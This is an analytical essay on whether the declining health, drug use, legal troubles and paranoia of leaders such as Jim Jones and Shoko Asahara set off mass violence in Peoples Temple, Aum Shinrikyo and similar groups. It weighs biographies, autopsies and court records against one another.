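# Leaders in decline and the turn to group violence

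## What is meant by a leader's decline setting off violence?

Between 1978 and 2000, six religious groups on five continents either ended in mass suicide and murder or turned to killing outsiders. Scholars call such groups new religious movements, meaning recently founded religions, while the press usually calls them cults. Each had formed around one or two leaders who claimed extraordinary gifts, and most of those leaders had serious problems by the end. Some were ill or thought they were. One took large amounts of drugs, several were being pursued by police or courts, and some had come to believe they were surrounded by enemies. "Leader decline" here means any such worsening in a leader's condition or position.

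The claim that a leader's decline set off violence can be strong or weak. The strong claim is that the decline caused the violence, and that the group would have stayed peaceful if the leader had stayed well, sober, free and calm. The weak claim is that the group was already prone to violence for other reasons, and the decline triggered it or determined when it happened. If the strong claim is right, an observer who wants to predict violence should watch the leader. If only the weak claim is right, the observer also needs to know what the followers believe, how isolated they are and who is putting pressure on them from outside. Popular accounts tend to make the strong claim. Dawson (2009), in *Crises of Charismatic Legitimacy and Violent Behavior in New Religious Movements*, objects that a leader's derangement does not explain why anyone followed.

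### The six groups

- Peoples Temple was a Californian church whose leader, Jim Jones, had moved to Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana, with many of its members. On 18 November 1978 members shot dead a visiting congressman and four other people at a nearby airstrip, and almost everyone at Jonestown then died of cyanide poisoning, for a total of 918 deaths.
- The Branch Davidians, an offshoot of Seventh-day Adventism under David Koresh, lived at Mount Carmel, near Waco, Texas, where a gun battle with federal agents on 28 February 1993 began a 51-day siege. Four agents and at least 82 Davidians died, most of them in the fire that ended the siege on 19 April.
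- The Order of the Solar Temple, an esoteric order under Joseph Di Mambro and Luc Jouret, carried out ritual murders and suicides in Switzerland and Quebec in October 1994. More members died in France in December 1995 and in Quebec in March 1997, which brought the total to 74.
- Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group under Shoko Asahara, murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby in November 1989 and released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Counts of the dead from the underground attack run from twelve to fourteen, and the sociologist John Walliss, in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*, links the group to at least 23 other murders before it.
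- Heaven's Gate was a Californian group whose members expected a spaceship to carry them to a higher level of existence. In March 1997 its leader, Marshall Applewhite, and 38 followers killed themselves, believing that the ship was travelling behind the Hale-Bopp comet.
- The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, in Uganda, had several leaders, chief among them Credonia Mwerinde and Joseph Kibwetere. On 17 March 2000 hundreds of members burned to death in a building at Kanungu, and searchers then found hundreds more bodies in graves at the group's properties; estimates of the total run from about 780 to more than 1,000.

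Some of these figures are firmer than others. For Jonestown, the disagreement is mostly about whom to include. San Diego State University's *How many people died on November 18?* breaks the 918 deaths down into 909 at Jonestown itself, five at the airstrip and four at the Temple's house in Georgetown, the capital. Of the 909, Jones and a follower named Annie Moore died of gunshot wounds, and the other 907 died of cyanide. The dead included 304 minors. Some sources give a total of 914. San Diego State University's *Why are there differences in the final death toll* explains that this can mean either the number of bodies the military removed from Jonestown and the airstrip or the number of Temple members who died, which happen to be the same.

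The fire at Waco made it hard to count the dead. In *Final Report to the Deputy Attorney General*, the special counsel John Danforth (2000) based "at least 82" on recovered bodies, left out two unborn children, and declined to give an exact number because the fire had burned and mingled so many remains. *David Koresh and the Branch Davidians*, from CDAMM, a research centre on apocalyptic movements, gives the same total, with six Davidians dying on the day of the raid and 76 on the day of the fire. The U.S. Department of Justice's earlier *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas* gives 80. There is little dispute about the number of Solar Temple deaths. Mayer's *Our Terrestrial Journey is Coming to an End* gives 53, 16 and five deaths for the three episodes, and Bitter Winter, a magazine on religion, divides the 53 among one site in Quebec (five bodies) and two in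 Switzerland (23 and 25).

The Ugandan death toll is uncertain. Police had counted 924 dead when Deseret News published *Cult's death toll 924 and climbing* in March 2000, but by July they had settled on 778, according to a news report archived by CESNUR, a centre for the study of new religions. The Uganda Human Rights Commission's *The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God Indicted* (2002) gives more than 500 dead in the fire and about 1,000 in all, and adds that the number might have risen further if the government had not suspended the exhumations. It is also unclear which leader's decline is relevant. The newspaper New Vision, in *Kanungu Masaacre* (2025), recalls the commission's finding that Mwerinde ran the movement and had recruited Kibwetere, a wealthy and respected man, as its public face. Bromley and Melton, in *Violence and Religion in Perspective*, thought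 there was too little information on this case for a meaningful analysis, and it is weaker evidence than the other five cases.

### Four forms of decline

A leader's illness counts as decline whether it is real or only believed. Di Mambro had cancer, liver failure and diabetes. Applewhite was convinced he was dying of cancer, but the autopsy showed that he was wrong. Walliss writes that all of these groups' leaders except Kibwetere were in real or perceived ill health before the end, though Walliss gives no details for Koresh.

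Jones is the clearest case of drug dependence. At Jonestown he took painkillers, tranquillisers and amphetamines, and residents heard him slurring his words over the loudspeakers.

Legal jeopardy means a threat to the leader from courts, police or official investigators. The agents who came to Mount Carmel on 28 February 1993 had a warrant to arrest Koresh on federal firearms and explosives charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

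Growing paranoia is a persistent, unwarranted belief that others intend harm. The word describes behaviour and is a diagnosis only where a clinician has made one. Asahara stood for the Japanese parliament in 1990, predicted that he would win the most votes, and received 1,783 out of roughly 500,000. He took the result as the public's scornful rejection of salvation, announced that Aum would now save only its own members, and had the group secretly begin work on biological and chemical weapons against its supposed enemies. Aum had real opponents by then, including former members and recruits' families, so it can be hard to say where reasonable fear ends and paranoia begins.

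In practice, the forms of decline overlap. Heavy amphetamine use can make a person suspicious, and a leader who expects arrest has some reason to distrust strangers. Legal jeopardy also often comes after violence or preparations for it. Federal agents, for example, obtained a warrant for Koresh because they believed the Davidians were breaking weapons laws. When decline and violence appear together, the decline may have helped to produce the violence, the violence may have produced the decline, or something else, such as a run of defections and demands for money back, may have led to both.

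### Conditions, precipitants and sufficient causes

Three terms help distinguish the strong claims from the weak ones. A predisposing condition makes violence more likely over a long period but does not determine when it starts. A precipitant is an event or change that sets off violence in a group already prone to it. A sufficient cause leads to violence wherever it occurs, regardless of other conditions.

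Heaven's Gate shows how these kinds of cause differ. Applewhite founded the group in the early 1970s with Bonnie Lu Nettles, and the two at first taught that followers would board the spaceship in their living bodies. After Nettles died of cancer in 1985, the group came to believe instead that the body was only a container, which the soul could leave behind. This belief was a predisposing condition, and members lived with it for about twelve years. Applewhite's failing health in the 1990s is the candidate for a precipitant, because he had taught that he was the only way to the higher level and the group had no provision for a successor. But a leader's illness was not a sufficient cause, since the group had gone on living after Nettles fell ill and died. The causes are also hard to separate, because Nettles's death helped create the belief that made Applewhite's illness so dangerous.

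The weak claim is that decline is a precipitant. The strong claim, in its most ambitious version, is that decline is a sufficient cause. This fails as a general rule, because religious leaders often fall ill, grow old and go to court, whereas Bromley and Melton estimate that the groups involved in collective violence of this kind are a tiny proportion of the more than 2,000 religious groups in the United States alone. A more careful version is that decline was what turned some particular group from a peaceful course to a violent one. This version avoids the objection, but only the details of each case can show whether it is true.

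Walliss mostly supports the weak claim. He argues that what he calls crises of charismatic authority, in which a leader can no longer give followers convincing proof of special gifts, are "rarely sufficient causes" of violence. He thinks that in Peoples Temple, the Solar Temple and Aum, these crises combined with real or perceived outside opposition. Here he draws on the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger, whose "fragile millennial group" turns violent when internal pressures and outside opposition together threaten the goal it values most. In Heaven's Gate and the Ugandan movement, however, internal crises seem to him to have been enough. His conclusions apply only partly to leader decline, because his category also includes failed prophecies and the exposure of faked miracles, which can happen to a leader in perfect health.

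Bromley and Melton instead treat the violence as the product of a series of exchanges between a movement and the society around it, in which either side may escalate the conflict and the outcome stays open until late. On that view, a police raid or a hostile campaign could set off the violence whatever the leader's condition. Walliss himself accepts that outside pressure describes what happened at Waco well.

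### Why the condition of a charismatic leader matters

Most organisations survive a director's illness, but these groups might not. The explanation draws on *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, in which the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) distinguished three grounds on which people accept another's right to command. Legal authority rests on rules, traditional authority on long custom, and charismatic authority on devotion to one person in whom followers see exceptional or superhuman powers.

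Weber holds that charisma depends on a relationship between leader and followers, although in everyday speech it is a quality a person has. The sociologist asks only whether followers believe the prophet has the gift and act accordingly, not whether he truly has it. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) likewise derives charismatic authority more from the recognition of followers than from the magnetism of leaders. But Weber remarked that no prophet has ever thought his gift depended on the opinion of the masses. In the prophet's view, followers have a duty to recognise it, and those who do not are at fault. A leader who thinks this way will easily mistake doubt for betrayal.

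This kind of belief needs continued proof. The prophet must work miracles and the warlord must win, and if they go too long without success, or their followers stop benefiting, they are likely to lose their authority. Weber's example was the emperor of China, whose claim to rule depended so heavily on heaven's favour that a drought or a flood could force him to do public penance or even to abdicate.

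A charismatic leader also has no office to fall back on. Under what Weber calls legal authority, people obey an impersonal order, and obey an official only within the limits of the post. A deputy can take over when the official is ill, and a superior can step in when the official behaves badly. A charismatic leader's staff are disciples whom the leader calls personally. They have no fixed powers, salaries or careers, and no rules for what to do when the leader is unfit. Thomas Robbins concludes in *Charisma*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, that such leadership lacks both institutional restraints and supports. It also lacks any regular procedure for handing on authority.

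Decline can therefore hurt a charismatic leader in two ways, as evidence against the leader's gift and as a threat to the only person who can hold the group together. It need not do either. Followers often accept bad news without losing faith, and Walliss expects most groups to come through such crises undamaged, for instance by reading a rebuff as proof that the outside world is corrupt. Weber's account explains why a failing leader might lose authority, but followers who lose faith can leave, so it doesn't explain why so many people in these groups killed or died.

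The question now also applies to AI systems. Some people already treat chatbots as spiritual guides, and although Weber wrote only about human leaders, an authority that depends on followers' recognition could conceivably attach to a machine. An AI system cannot fall ill or become dependent on drugs. If decline tipped the human groups into violence, a group centred on an AI might lack that trigger. It might equally have some counterpart to it, or the AI might behave like a leader in decline without being ill or afraid, or the decline that matters might occur in the people around the AI. How much these possibilities matter depends largely on whether decline really set off the violence in the human cases, as people believe.

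## What state was Jim Jones in before the deaths at Jonestown?

Jones showed all four forms of decline. By November 1978 he was dependent on barbiturates, said he had cancer, was fighting a custody case in two countries and was accusing even his closest companions of treason. His fears of persecution go back at least to 1961 and his drug abuse to about 1970, but most reports of slurring and staggering come from his last year. He first raised the idea of mass suicide in 1973, so the order of events matters a great deal to the claim that his decline caused the deaths.

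Many of the witnesses had suffered because of Jones. Tim Reiterman, who co-wrote a long biography of Jones, was one of the reporters Temple gunmen shot at the airstrip. Jones's son Stephan, who was in Georgetown when the others died, described his father's condition to a researcher fourteen years later. Rebecca Moore, a scholar of religion, lost two sisters at Jonestown, both close to Jones. She warns in *Understanding Jonestown and Peoples Temple* (2009) that the first accounts came mostly from people hostile to the group, because so few others were left to speak.

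### Fears and staged attacks in Indiana

In February 1961 the city of Indianapolis made Jones, then a 29-year-old preacher, director of its Human Rights Commission. He used the post to integrate restaurants and a cinema, and to get himself into the newspapers. He soon told reporters about hate letters and more than seventy-five crank calls. *Raven* (Reiterman and Jacobs, 1982) also lists a swastika on the church door, a stick of dynamite in its coal pile and a dead cat thrown at his house. A woman spat on his wife, Marceline, who was carrying their adopted black son. Reiterman and Jacobs find this incident the hardest to doubt.

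Other attacks look invented. Jones jumped up from a church lunch shouting that there was glass in his food, but Russell Winberg, the assistant pastor who had served it, had seen none. Winberg and his wife were also getting silent phone calls in the early morning. When they told Jones that a lawyer was about to have the line traced, he turned red and advised against it, and the calls stopped. One evening at some friends' home, a window broke while Jones was alone in the room. He pointed to a rock on the floor and blamed racists, but his hosts noticed that the glass had fallen outward. Marceline defended him, which ended her friendship with the hosts. She later told Stephan she had known Jones staged the attack.

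Jones was a fraud, but he also had fears that brought him no publicity. Edwin Wilson, a minister in Cincinnati, and his wife, Audrey, who knew him well in these years, saw him terrified of being murdered one night and sure he was dying on another. He was afraid of heights and flying, and constantly afraid of nuclear war. He also fainted under stress, and Marceline, a nurse, revived him with injections of what she called vitamin B12. He blamed the fainting on his liver or on cancer. Reiterman and Jacobs believe that he faked at least some of these fits, and that he staged attacks on himself partly to convince people around him that he wasn't paranoid.

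Some psychological writing on Jones diagnoses him with delusional disorder, in which a person holds false but conceivable beliefs for a month or more while otherwise functioning fairly normally. This account follows a model by the sociologist Stephen Kent that combines biological, psychological and social causes. It adds Jones's drug dependence and religious irrationality, and concludes that violence was inevitable once a leader like this had followers who obeyed without question, which is close to the purest form of the strong claim.

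Jones's fears began before his drug abuse, so drugs cannot have created them, which supports part of the argument. But the diagnosis rests on biographies rather than a clinician's examination, and the staged attacks fit it badly, because Jones knew that no racist had thrown a rock he threw himself. If his state of mind made violence inevitable, it is also odd that he led the Temple for another seventeen years before the deaths, some of them as a respected figure in San Francisco politics.

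### Drugs and the first talk of suicide

The first reports of drug abuse date from about 1970, when the Temple was in California. *From Jones the Person to Jonestown the Community* (Maaga, 1998) quotes a passage from *Raven* in which Jones had reportedly begun taking stimulants, painkillers and tranquillisers to suit his mood. Marceline once seized his supply and flushed it down the toilet while he struggled with her. A member who left in 1973 thought Jones was probably using narcotics heavily by then.

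Brittni Criglow reports in *You Don't Tell God He's Got a Drug Problem* that an associate pastor, David Wise, found dextroamphetamine in Jones's toiletry bag in the early 1970s. Jones used amphetamines to keep up his energy during long services and barbiturates to come down afterwards. Around this time he also began wearing dark glasses. He said they protected followers from the holy energy in his eyes, but they also hid the redness. Most members knew nothing of the drugs, and the Temple was running a well-regarded rehabilitation programme for addicts.

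According to Reiterman and Jacobs, Jones first spoke of mass suicide in 1973, several months after a San Francisco newspaper ran a hostile series about the Temple. As he first described it, he would stay alive to explain the deaths to the world. Jack Beam, an aide since the Temple's years in Indiana, protested that Jones should die with everyone else. Hardly anyone else objected to the idea.

A rehearsal followed in 1975 or 1976. Jones gathered the planning commission, a leadership body of about a hundred, and served them wine, which Temple rules normally forbade. When everyone had drunk some, he told them it was poisoned and they would be dead within forty-five minutes. Armed guards would shoot anyone who tried to leave. A few people who knew there was no poison slid off their chairs and pretended to die. Nobody asked for an antidote or questioned his right to decide, and some asked whether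 the children could have the drink too. Jones then announced that the wine was harmless and had two women interview the others to find out who had believed him. About half had. The sceptics had mostly doubted the acting, and few doubted that Jones would poison them.

Jones was already taking drugs, which may have played some part in this. His son Stephan thought he was "pretty lost long before Jonestown", and heavy amphetamine use can produce grandiose ideas as well as suspicion. But Jones was still thinking clearly enough to plan this test, brief the actors and survey the results. He was also entertaining some of the most important politicians in California in the same room. The incapacity people later saw at Jonestown cannot explain an idea he had already been promoting for several years.

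A dying man's wish to take his followers with him cannot explain the 1973 plan, since the leader was to survive it. Reiterman and Jacobs think that Jones wanted above all to keep his enemies from bringing him down. If the movement chose when and how it died, it could not be defeated, and it would have a place in history beside the Jews at Masada. On this reading, the plan was a response to the threat of exposure and would have made sense to Jones whether he was ill or well.

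### The Stoen case and the siege

The threat of exposure became serious in July 1977, when the magazine *New West* published the accounts of ten former members. They described all-night confession sessions and punishments in which members who broke rules had to box stronger ones. That summer Jones and hundreds of followers moved to Guyana. According to Criglow, Jones kept overreacting to troubles that his earlier overreactions had caused.

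The most dangerous legal case was a custody dispute over a boy named John Victor. His mother, Grace Stoen, had left the Temple without him, and Jones claimed him as his own son. Her husband, Tim, who had been one of Jones's chief advisers, later joined her in trying to get the boy back. According to Maaga, members widely accepted that Jones was the father, and the Temple was raising John Victor as a future leader. In August 1977 a California court gave Grace custody. Jones refused to hand the boy over, and Jonestown residents tore up the summons.

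In September a lawyer acting for Grace went to Guyana and got a court order requiring the Temple to produce the child. Jones told residents that Jonestown was under attack and kept them on guard for about six days, armed with machetes and whatever else they had. Temple members warned the Guyanese government by radio that the community would die before it gave up the child. The alert ended after officials assured Temple members that no troops were coming.

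Jones combined a real court order with a false threat of invasion, much as he had mixed true and false threats in Indianapolis. His son Stephan told Maaga that Jones once claimed a gunman was shooting at him from the jungle and sent Stephan to find the man. Stephan knew the forest well and could see that nobody could have approached from that direction. According to A&E, he also recalled that during the all-night emergency meetings Jones called White Nights, his father would cry that snipers were after him and that soldiers were coming to take the children and torture them.

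Jones faced considerable real opposition, even without the snipers. Former members and members' families had formed the Concerned Relatives, which lobbied officials and the press and eventually persuaded Congressman Leo Ryan to visit Jonestown. Jones also believed that the FBI, the customs service and the postal service, among others, were investigating him. Criglow considers these fears justified and argues that amphetamines made them stronger.

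The custody dispute mattered to others besides Jones. Carolyn Layton, his companion and one of Rebecca Moore's sisters, wrote to the Guyanese government that losing John Victor would encourage other relatives to make the same attempt. When the group decided to resist, she wrote, its members felt that "our resolve could easily end up in violence or death." Minutes from December 1977 show that Jones took the same position on another family. On the 20th he collapsed at a community meeting, supposedly from low blood sugar, and received oxygen. On the 21st he refused a demand that the Temple bring the Oliver children to Georgetown, saying "we would rather die." Although he made this threat a day after his collapse, he was responding to the demand for the children.

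### His last year

Several people noticed Jones's health worsen from the end of 1977, when his mother died at Jonestown. Deborah Layton Blakey, a trusted aide who arrived that December after some months apart from him, thought he was a physical wreck. He had gained a lot of weight. He complained to her of cancer, heart trouble, a fungal infection of the lungs and a recurring fever that reached 105 degrees Fahrenheit. He was treating himself with painkillers, tranquillisers and amphetamines. She fled in May 1978 and warned that he was planning a mass suicide.

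Followers had an innocent explanation for his condition. When the leadership had residents write about "Dad's worst pain", several mentioned his blood sugar, and many blamed his poor health on the selfish people who wore him out. Maaga thinks that members took the illness as a sign of how much he was giving to the cause. On Weber's account, failing powers should weaken a prophet's authority, but Jones had found a way to benefit from his sickness. Chris Hatcher, a psychologist who interviewed many survivors, believed that most members knew something was wrong but did not want to know more, because knowing would have made them question their own sacrifices.

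By the summer of 1978, Jones's decline was harder to ignore. Andrea Walker, who lived at Jonestown for six months from March 1978, said she had enjoyed it until August, when Jones began holding meetings every night. He was too sick to attend and addressed residents by loudspeaker from his house, in a slurred voice. His son Stephan remembered him staggering in front of residents and urinating off a boardwalk a few yards from where people were meeting. Another son, Jimmy, found him almost comatose in bed and dragged him into the shower, where Jones told him that his wife, Marceline, was trying to poison him.

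On 7 November two officials from the U.S. embassy came to lunch. They reported that Jones behaved erratically, slurred his speech, was confused, wore a surgical mask and appeared to need help standing up. Their report is valuable because they were neither his followers nor his relatives, although Maaga takes it from Rebecca Moore's earlier book and not from the embassy's files.

Jones had also become suspicious of the people closest to him. In the autumn Stephan found his father screaming at Carolyn Layton in a Russian accent and calling her a traitor and a counterrevolutionary. Jones believed he was the reincarnation of Lenin, and the accent was familiar, but his hostility towards her was new. Soon afterwards he pointed a revolver at Stephan and threatened to shoot, and Layton talked him out of it. Yet he could still put on an act. When another aide, Teri Buford, defected in late October,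 Jones claimed to be having a heart attack, and everyone close to him knew he was pretending.

Jones's condition seems to have varied from day to day. A&E's *How Did Jim Jones Really Die?* (2018) describes a recording from about two weeks before the deaths in which he cries as he scolds two children for pulling the wings off a fly and tells them how precious life is.

### What the autopsy found

Pathologists examined Jones's body twice, both times too late to settle much. Leslie Mootoo, a Guyanese government pathologist, began work at Jonestown on 21 November, after the body had lain in the tropical heat for three days. He concluded that Jones had died of a gunshot wound to the head and told American investigators that he had found no cyanide, according to the FBI's *Serial 1894-10* (1978). His dissection was only partial, but he testified that he had looked at Jones's abdomen and seen nothing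 abnormal, according to *The Forensic Investigation of Jonestown Conducted by Dr. Leslie Mootoo*.

American military pathologists carried out a fuller autopsy on 15 December, after mortuary staff had embalmed Jones's body. They found pentobarbital, a barbiturate sedative, at levels within the generally accepted lethal range in the liver and kidneys. The level in the brain, which matters most for breathing and other vital functions, was below that range. They thought the drug had not killed him because of this lower level, and because people can develop tolerance to barbiturates over time and the lethal dose varies from person to person.

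Writers often read more into the autopsy report than the pathologists did. Maaga treats it as showing that Jones had taken pentobarbital long enough to build up a tolerance. That is a reasonable inference, given how many people saw him drugged, but the pathologists noted only that such tolerance can develop. Some accounts also misidentify the drug as phenobarbital, a different and longer-acting barbiturate. Jonestown's pharmacy stocked phenobarbital too, but the autopsy found pentobarbital.

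It is also unclear what other drugs Jones had taken. Cowan's covering letter on the seven autopsies his institute performed (*Col. William Cowan Report on Autopsies to Justice Department*, 1979) mentions "various other drugs in non-lethal amounts" without linking them to particular bodies. Cowan was mainly concerned with cyanide, which breaks down quickly, and explained that embalming had made it even harder to detect.

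The pathologists found none of the diseases Jones had claimed to have, but he may still have been seriously ill. Carlton Goodlett, his San Francisco doctor, examined him about three months before the deaths. A&E reports that Jones had a deep cough and had been running a temperature of about 100 degrees Fahrenheit for six weeks. Goodlett feared a dangerous lung infection and urged him to get treatment at once. Goodlett later said he did not think Jones could have lived more than a few weeks longer without it. Fielding McGehee, a researcher who runs the Jonestown archive with Rebecca Moore, thinks Jones may have been dying.

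These findings are compatible, since Jones may have lied about having cancer and still been seriously ill with something else. A pathologist would probably have seen signs of advanced cancer, but could more easily have missed an infection in a decomposed and embalmed body. If Jones also believed he was dying, that could have affected his decisions, but he had made such claims since his years in Indiana, and it is hard to tell when he meant them.

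### Was he in amphetamine withdrawal?

Criglow offers another explanation for Jones's last months. In late 1978 Jones had none of the energy that amphetamines had once given him. The pathologists reported no amphetamines in his body, and none appear in the surviving pharmacy records, which list Valium, Thorazine and Quaaludes. In October 1978 a Temple nurse was searching Georgetown for injectable Valium, and the order did not include amphetamines either. Criglow infers that his supply had ended after six or seven years of chronic use, and that he did not give up the drug willingly. His aides may then have treated the withdrawal with more barbiturates and painkillers. She suggests that this could explain his depression, lack of self-control and thoughts of suicide.

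This is her own conjecture, drawn partly from her experience with the drug. Barbiturates alone can cause slurred speech, unsteadiness and confusion, which is a simpler explanation for much of what people saw. The pharmacy records may not cover Jones's private supply, and Criglow has not found an original list of the drugs in his cabin. According to Blakey's account, Jones was taking amphetamines in December 1977, so any withdrawal must have started after that. Withdrawal might have made him more willing to act in November 1978, but it could not have given him the idea, which was about five years old by then.

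### Who was running Jonestown?

Jones needed help to stand up, so he could not have run a settlement of about a thousand people alone. Most writers still treat him as having decided that everyone should die. Maaga argues that his incapacity and the move to Guyana shifted authority to his inner circle, especially the women. She suggests that this may have included the authority to carry out the suicides.

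Part of her argument is about the work the settlement needed. In California the Temple was recruiting, and Jones's preaching and supposed healings brought people in. At Jonestown the Temple had to grow food and care for the old and the very young. Jones knew little about farming or carpentry, and department heads worked with considerable freedom. A doctor and trained nurses looked after the sick. Rebecca Moore's father, a Methodist minister, visited in May 1978 and was struck that the residents adored Jones much less than the congregations in San Francisco and Los Angeles had.

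Marceline managed Jones's drugs in the early years, but at Jonestown Annie Moore, Carolyn Layton's younger sister, took over. As the nurse with access to the community's drug supply, she was the only person who knew how much he was taking. In one letter she told him she did not mind being his nurse and apologised for seeming irritated when she was trying to get him to sleep.

The best documentary evidence of Jones's state comes from July 1978. The agenda for a meeting on 1 July included a reminder that Jones wanted to discuss a "new management idea". According to the minutes of another meeting, "the new system of Troika" had been explained to every department by 4 July, and the next day the troika met the residents' advisory committee. Maaga takes this to mean that two other people now shared the central leadership with Jones. Around the same date, members of the security team answered a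 written question about what they would do if he died. In September he wrote to his bank to remove himself as a signatory on his accounts, leaving Marceline in control and giving Carolyn Layton a power of attorney that would survive his death.

People close to Jones then began to show him open disrespect. One evening that autumn his adopted son Tim imitated his slurred speech over the public address system. Nobody had mocked Jones this way before, and residents were astonished when Tim went unpunished. Maria Katsaris, another woman in the inner circle, refused to let Jones stage a fake kidnapping of John Victor because it would terrify the boy. Stephan had never before heard her question his father's decisions.

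This evidence shows convincingly that Jones was losing respect and leaving more of the work to others, but it is much weaker evidence that somebody else had taken charge. None of the documents describes the troika's powers. Maaga reports that *Raven* names its members as Carolyn Layton, Harriet Tropp (a law student) and Jones's adopted son Johnny, which would leave Jones out, but the book gives no source. Maaga acknowledges that Jones may have set up the troika himself. The letter to the bank could equally have been a precaution Jones took because he expected to lose a lawsuit. Stephan, on whom Maaga relies heavily, did not think Annie Moore had much authority to make decisions.

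Some of the same papers also show how much people still deferred to Jones. Mary Lou Clancey, the only security worker whose answer Maaga quotes, said she would do her best to serve under a new leadership if Jones had designated it. Tish Leroy, a Temple accountant, complained privately to Jones about the lies she had to put up with and added that she would never leave. When Dick Tropp, Harriet's brother, thought a suicide rehearsal had gone badly, he wrote to Jones about it. In a recording from about October 1978, the settlement's doctor, Larry Schacht, credits Jones with saving several dying patients and says that one man died because he had called on Jesus instead. This recording qualifies Maaga's statement that there is no sign of Jones performing healings at Jonestown.

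The events of 18 November also count against her argument. Moore (1985), in *The Last To Die*, concludes that Jones planned Ryan's death carefully. He sent a follower, Larry Layton, to destroy the congressman's plane in the air, and when he learned there would be two planes, he sent gunmen to the airstrip as well. In his 2008 preface to a new edition of *Raven*, Reiterman also holds Jones responsible for the outcome and says he ordered that the children be killed first. In a recording of the final meeting, Jones tells the residents what has happened and urges them to drink the poison. One woman, Christine Miller, argues with him, and the crowd shouts down the few who object. If these accounts are right, Jones could still plan and command eleven days after the embassy officials found him confused. He may have been having a better day, or his aides may have done more of the planning than the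 accounts suggest.

Maaga believes that if Ryan had put off his visit until the new year, Jones would have stepped down or died within several months, or his aides would have eased him out, though she admits this is conjecture. If she is right, Jones was growing weaker, and since he had done the most to promote mass suicide, further decline might have made the deaths less likely. But the inner circle had its own reasons for seeing no way out. Its members were exhausted and depressed, and had spent years denouncing everyone who left as a traitor. Breaking up the community would have meant giving in to the defectors, and by that autumn anyone who proposed it would have looked like a traitor too.

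## Did Shoko Asahara's decline come before Aum Shinrikyo's killings?

Aum's members had murdered four people by the end of 1989, more than four years before followers noticed that Asahara looked ill. Illness therefore cannot have started the killings. Fear of exposure fits the dates much better, because the first victims were people who could have told the police or the public what Aum had done. It is harder to tell whether paranoia came first, because Asahara was already talking about conspiracies before anyone died but became far more suspicious afterwards, when he had crimes to hide.

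The dates of the violence are firmer than most of the dates for Jonestown. Several senior members confessed, courts convicted more than a hundred people, and *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, lists the 13 cases in which Asahara was convicted. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, by Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, gives a longer chronology. The evidence about Asahara's health is much poorer, mostly followers' memories and rumours.

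| Date | Violence and preparations | Asahara's condition and legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | None (Aum did not yet exist) | A court fines him for selling unlicensed medicines |
| Autumn 1988 | Beatings begin; a member, Terayuki Majima, dies in training and leaders hide the death | Frustrated at members' slow progress; no reports of illness |
| February 1989 | Followers murder Shuji Taguchi | Taguchi was about to reveal Majima's death |
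| November 1989 | Followers murder the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto, his wife and their baby | Sakamoto was threatening to sue for fraud |
| Spring 1990 | Weapons programme begins; a first biological attack fails | Loses the election and claims a conspiracy against Aum |
| 1993 | Followers make sarin; more biological attacks fail | Begins to mention sarin in sermons |
| 1994 | Murders of suspected spies; sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto | Claims that enemies are gassing Aum; often looks ill |
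| March 1995 | Sarin attack on the Tokyo underground | Learns that a police raid is likely |

### Asahara before Aum

Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto in 1955, had very poor sight from birth and went to a boarding school for the blind. He was violent long before he had followers. According to the 2004 judgment that sentenced him to death, published by the Courts of Japan, he punched a man in the head several times in a hotel room in June 1976. The man had left a massage business that Asahara helped to run, and Asahara thought he was smirking at being told off for it. A court fined Asahara 15,000 yen.

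Asahara's second conviction is the earliest event that might be called a decline. In June 1982 he sold two unlicensed medicines 19 times in eleven days, and the next month a Tokyo court fined him 200,000 yen. Reader writes that this caused him great mental distress. Walliss adds that he spent 20 days in jail, that his business went bankrupt, and that he and his wife were so ashamed that they left home only at night, to buy food. But Shimazono (1995), in *In the Wake of Aum*, draws on one of Aum's magazines and says only that his wife was too upset to leave the house for several years.

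Asahara's conviction came six years before the first beatings. He opened a yoga class in Tokyo in 1984 with about fifteen followers, and by 1988 Aum had around 4,000 lay members and no known record of violence. He may have learned from the conviction how much damage exposure could do, but it came too early to have set off the killings.

### The first deaths

When Asahara opened a commune near Mount Fuji in August 1988, he was still saying that Aum could save the world. He had prophesied a catastrophe by the end of the century, which Aum could prevent by training 30,000 people to an advanced spiritual level. According to Walliss, only 113 members had by then given up ordinary life to train full time. Within weeks, Asahara was having reluctant members beaten, including his wife. Reader traces Aum's violence to Asahara's frustration.

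Majima died that autumn when exercises in cold water brought on heart failure. In a 2015 essay for Fair Observer, Reader explains that Asahara and his closest disciples feared the news would make the guru's training look dangerous and threaten Aum's status as a registered religion. They secretly cremated the body, which was itself a crime.

Taguchi had helped to hide the death. He lost faith in Asahara and said he would go to the police. In early February 1989, followers strangled him on Asahara's orders. Asahara justified the murder with a doctrine called poa, under which it was a kindness to Taguchi. In Tibetan Buddhism, the word refers to guiding a dead person's spirit towards a better rebirth. Asahara extended it to killing people before they could do something, such as harming Aum, that would condemn them to ages in hell.

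There is no sign that Asahara was ill at this time. Outside opposition does not explain Taguchi's murder well either, since most of it came after the killing. In April 1989 the authorities refused Aum's application for registration after complaints from former members and members' families, but they later reversed the decision. Hostile press coverage began in October, when relatives and former members also formed a victims' association and hired Sakamoto to represent them.

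Sakamoto looked into the "blood initiation", in which followers paid a million yen to drink a vial of Asahara's blood. Asahara had told them Kyoto University laboratories had tested his blood and found unique DNA. According to Walliss, Sakamoto discovered that no such tests had been done and threatened to make this public and sue for fraud. On 4 November 1989 followers broke into his home and killed him, his wife and their baby son. The police did not solve the case until members confessed in 1995.

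Reader's own chronology and the Ministry of Justice both date these murders to 1989. His essay for Fair Observer gives November 1990, which must be a slip. The later date would put the murders after Asahara's election defeat and make them look like the work of a man who already believed the world was conspiring against him.

Both murders protected secrets that could have ruined Asahara, so legal jeopardy fits them best of the four forms of decline, but only loosely. When Taguchi died, the danger was still that the police would find out about Majima, and Asahara had created that danger by choosing to hide an accident. Legal jeopardy also cannot explain the beatings, which began before there was anything to hide.

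### The election defeat

Aum's election defeat in February 1990 was very public. Its candidates had campaigned outside stations with followers who wore papier-mâché heads of Asahara and the Hindu god Ganesh and sang a song made up mostly of his name. The press ridiculed them, and every candidate lost heavily. Asahara, who had predicted he would come top of the poll, said a conspiracy had wrecked the campaign. In March he announced that a worldwide conspiracy was working against Aum.

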